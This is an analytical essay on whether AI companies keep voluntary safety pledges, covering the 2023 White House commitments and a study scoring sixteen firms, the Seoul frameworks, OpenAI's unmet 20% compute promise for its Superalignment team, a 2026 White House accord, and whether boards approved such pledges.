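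Some of these promises were fairly precise. Each company agreed to give access to its model weights only to staff whose jobs required it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. Others were too vague to break, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The companies accepted no penalties and no general deadline, and said they would keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

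The July text also covered only models more powerful than all those already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore keep selling its existing models untested without breaking its pledge. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

### Scores for sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

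The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia 50%, and Apple, which joined last, 13%. The averages varied even more by type of promise. The scores in the table come from Wang and colleagues, and the costs are rough judgements.

| Promise | Average score | Likely cost of keeping it |
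|---|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 92% | Nothing for companies that make no such models |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Low, and reports of strong abilities help sales |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Low, because almost any research counts |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Low for joining a forum, higher for giving a government access |
| Red-team models | 35% | Moderate, in staff and delayed releases |
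| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Low |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | Low for a large company |
| Secure model weights | 17% or 23% | High |

The last score depends on Palantir, a data-analysis company, which the paper counts as 0% in one place and 100% in another.

The companies did best on the promises that took the least effort. Half of them made no audio or image models, so they received full marks for labelling without doing anything. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by a US government institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving that institute access to their models, and only those two had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list.

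Cost doesn't explain every failure. Rewards for reporting flaws cost a large company very little and only work if outsiders hear about them, yet eight companies scored zero. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which a modest education programme would have satisfied. A company that signed only to improve its image would have had good reason to do these things first, so some of the failures look more like neglect than a deliberate decision to avoid the expense.

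A score of zero means that the researchers found too little evidence in the company's own publications. It doesn't prove that the company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret would get the same zero as one that leaves its weights exposed. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

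The study can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI and Anthropic had been red-teaming their models before the White House asked. A company that promises what it already does can keep the promise without changing anything, so its compliance reveals little about what it would do under pressure.

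An example with invented figures shows why it matters how much a company must sacrifice to keep a promise. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If a promise requires so little sacrifice that nearly all companies of both kinds keep it, keeping it barely changes those odds. If another promise requires a large sacrifice, and 60% of sincere companies but only 20% of insincere ones keep it, keeping it raises the chance that the company is sincere to 75%. Breaking it lowers the chance to 33%, which is far from proof of bad faith, because 40% of sincere companies break it too.

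### Testing access and the Seoul commitments

At Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Testing could delay a release just as a competitor was about to launch. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. Less than six months had passed since the summit, so changed circumstances are a weaker excuse here than for promises that lasted several years. However, the companies may still have been arguing over what access meant.

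Sixteen companies, including xAI, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the text, each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model that exceeded it.

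The Seoul text was stricter than the White House's in two ways. It made the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the deadline for the frameworks, and it committed companies to stop in some circumstances. But each company chose its own threshold for stopping, so a company that didn't want to stop could set it very high. There was again no penalty for breaking the pledge. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

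METR, the nonprofit that helped develop scaling policies, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul promise, and about a third of the signatories had not done so. The obligation to act when a model is too dangerous has hardly come up, because no signatory is known to have announced that a model crossed the level of risk it had defined as intolerable. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a pause under its Responsible Scaling Policy is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, yet no government appears to have objected.

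### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI scored highest in the study of the White House commitments, but one of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams. In July 2023, the month it accepted those commitments, it also made a more measurable promise about safety research. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and said it would give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

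OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but by these accounts executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

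The wording makes even these figures hard to judge. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, the promise could mean 20 units every year, or 5 units a year for four years. It could also mean 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that received 1% or 2% in its first year was on schedule, although OpenAI closed it before the large fourth-year share was due.

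OpenAI could have made this argument, but it did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Altman and Brockman thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was building more than theories about future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not dispute Leike's complaint or mention the 20%.

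Unlike most of the pledges in earlier cases, this one should have become easier to keep, because it covered a share of the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's supply was growing fast. If the supply grew tenfold, the full 20% pledged would amount to 2% of the new total. The refusals show that OpenAI's executives put other uses first almost immediately, but not that OpenAI would have refused in 2026, since the team was asking in the first year, when chips were scarcest.

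The sources disagree about when the trouble began, which matters for judging intent. Five said that access worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company, leaving the team without anyone senior enough to fight for its budget. That account suggests that some people meant the promise and that it failed when they lost influence. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If so, they began before anything had happened to weaken the promise, and the sceptics' explanation is much stronger. The two accounts are compatible, since a shortage can exist from the beginning and get worse. Sutskever probably meant the promise, because he needed the chips for his own research, but the executives who controlled the budget may never have agreed to give up what it required.

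### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists four layers of control that each company agreed to adopt:

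- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and does not name the auditors or specify what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law.

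Signing required very little change from some of them. Many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring point out, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had accepted the 2023 commitments. If the two men declined because they expected the accord to be a burden, signing it was more informative than it looks, but their reasons are not public.

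The signatories have since agreed to deadlines. At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By then they will also announce how they plan to introduce the internal controls, and they are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committees is the least firm, since the companies "will aim" to have them meet by 31 January to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still described the accord as nonbinding.

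These dates answer one of Wang and colleagues' complaints about the 2023 commitments, that nobody could tell when a company had done enough. Wang and colleagues also recommended that companies publish regular reports on what they had done to keep their promises. Nothing announced in December requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so outsiders may learn only that an auditor exists.

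### Asking whether the board approved

Whether signatories sought internal approval before making a pledge may show whether they meant it to bind, regardless of whether they later complied. In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement by their association, the Business Roundtable, committing to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita reasoned in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that a chief executive who thought he was changing his company's purpose would have asked the board first, because boards normally decide a company's most important questions.

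Bebchuk and Tallarita wrote to more than 170 of the companies, and 48 replied. Forty-seven said the board had not approved the decision to sign the statement, and one said it had. They concluded that most of the chief executives had not regarded the statement as a commitment to treat anyone differently.

One reply is that there was nothing to approve. When shareholders later asked signatories how they were carrying out the statement, many answered that it described how they already worked. If so, they weren't lying, but the statement promised nothing new. Another objection is that directors may have agreed informally, and nearly three-quarters of the companies never answered the survey. Bebchuk and Tallarita addressed part of this in a second study of signatories' governance documents up to the end of 2020. They found that most of the companies that had revised their guidelines since signing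 still put shareholders first.

The test is useful because it looks at what happened before the signing. A company may break a promise because of pressure that arose years later, but whether its chief executive consulted the board beforehand depends only on what he thought he was signing. Nobody appears to have asked the companies that signed the White House or Seoul commitments whether their boards were consulted, and no signatory is known to have announced a board vote on either. The same is true of the 2026 accord and OpenAI's 20% promise. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that no votes took place, since companies seldom publish what their boards discuss, but a researcher could repeat the 2020 survey by sending a few dozen letters.

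Among the earlier pledges, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to passing, because it left any amendment to the board. Google published its AI Principles under its chief executive's name, and no board vote on them is publicly known. The test is least useful for companies that one person controls. Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, each hold most of the votes, so their directors could hardly have refused to approve the accord, and a recorded vote would add little information beyond the signature.
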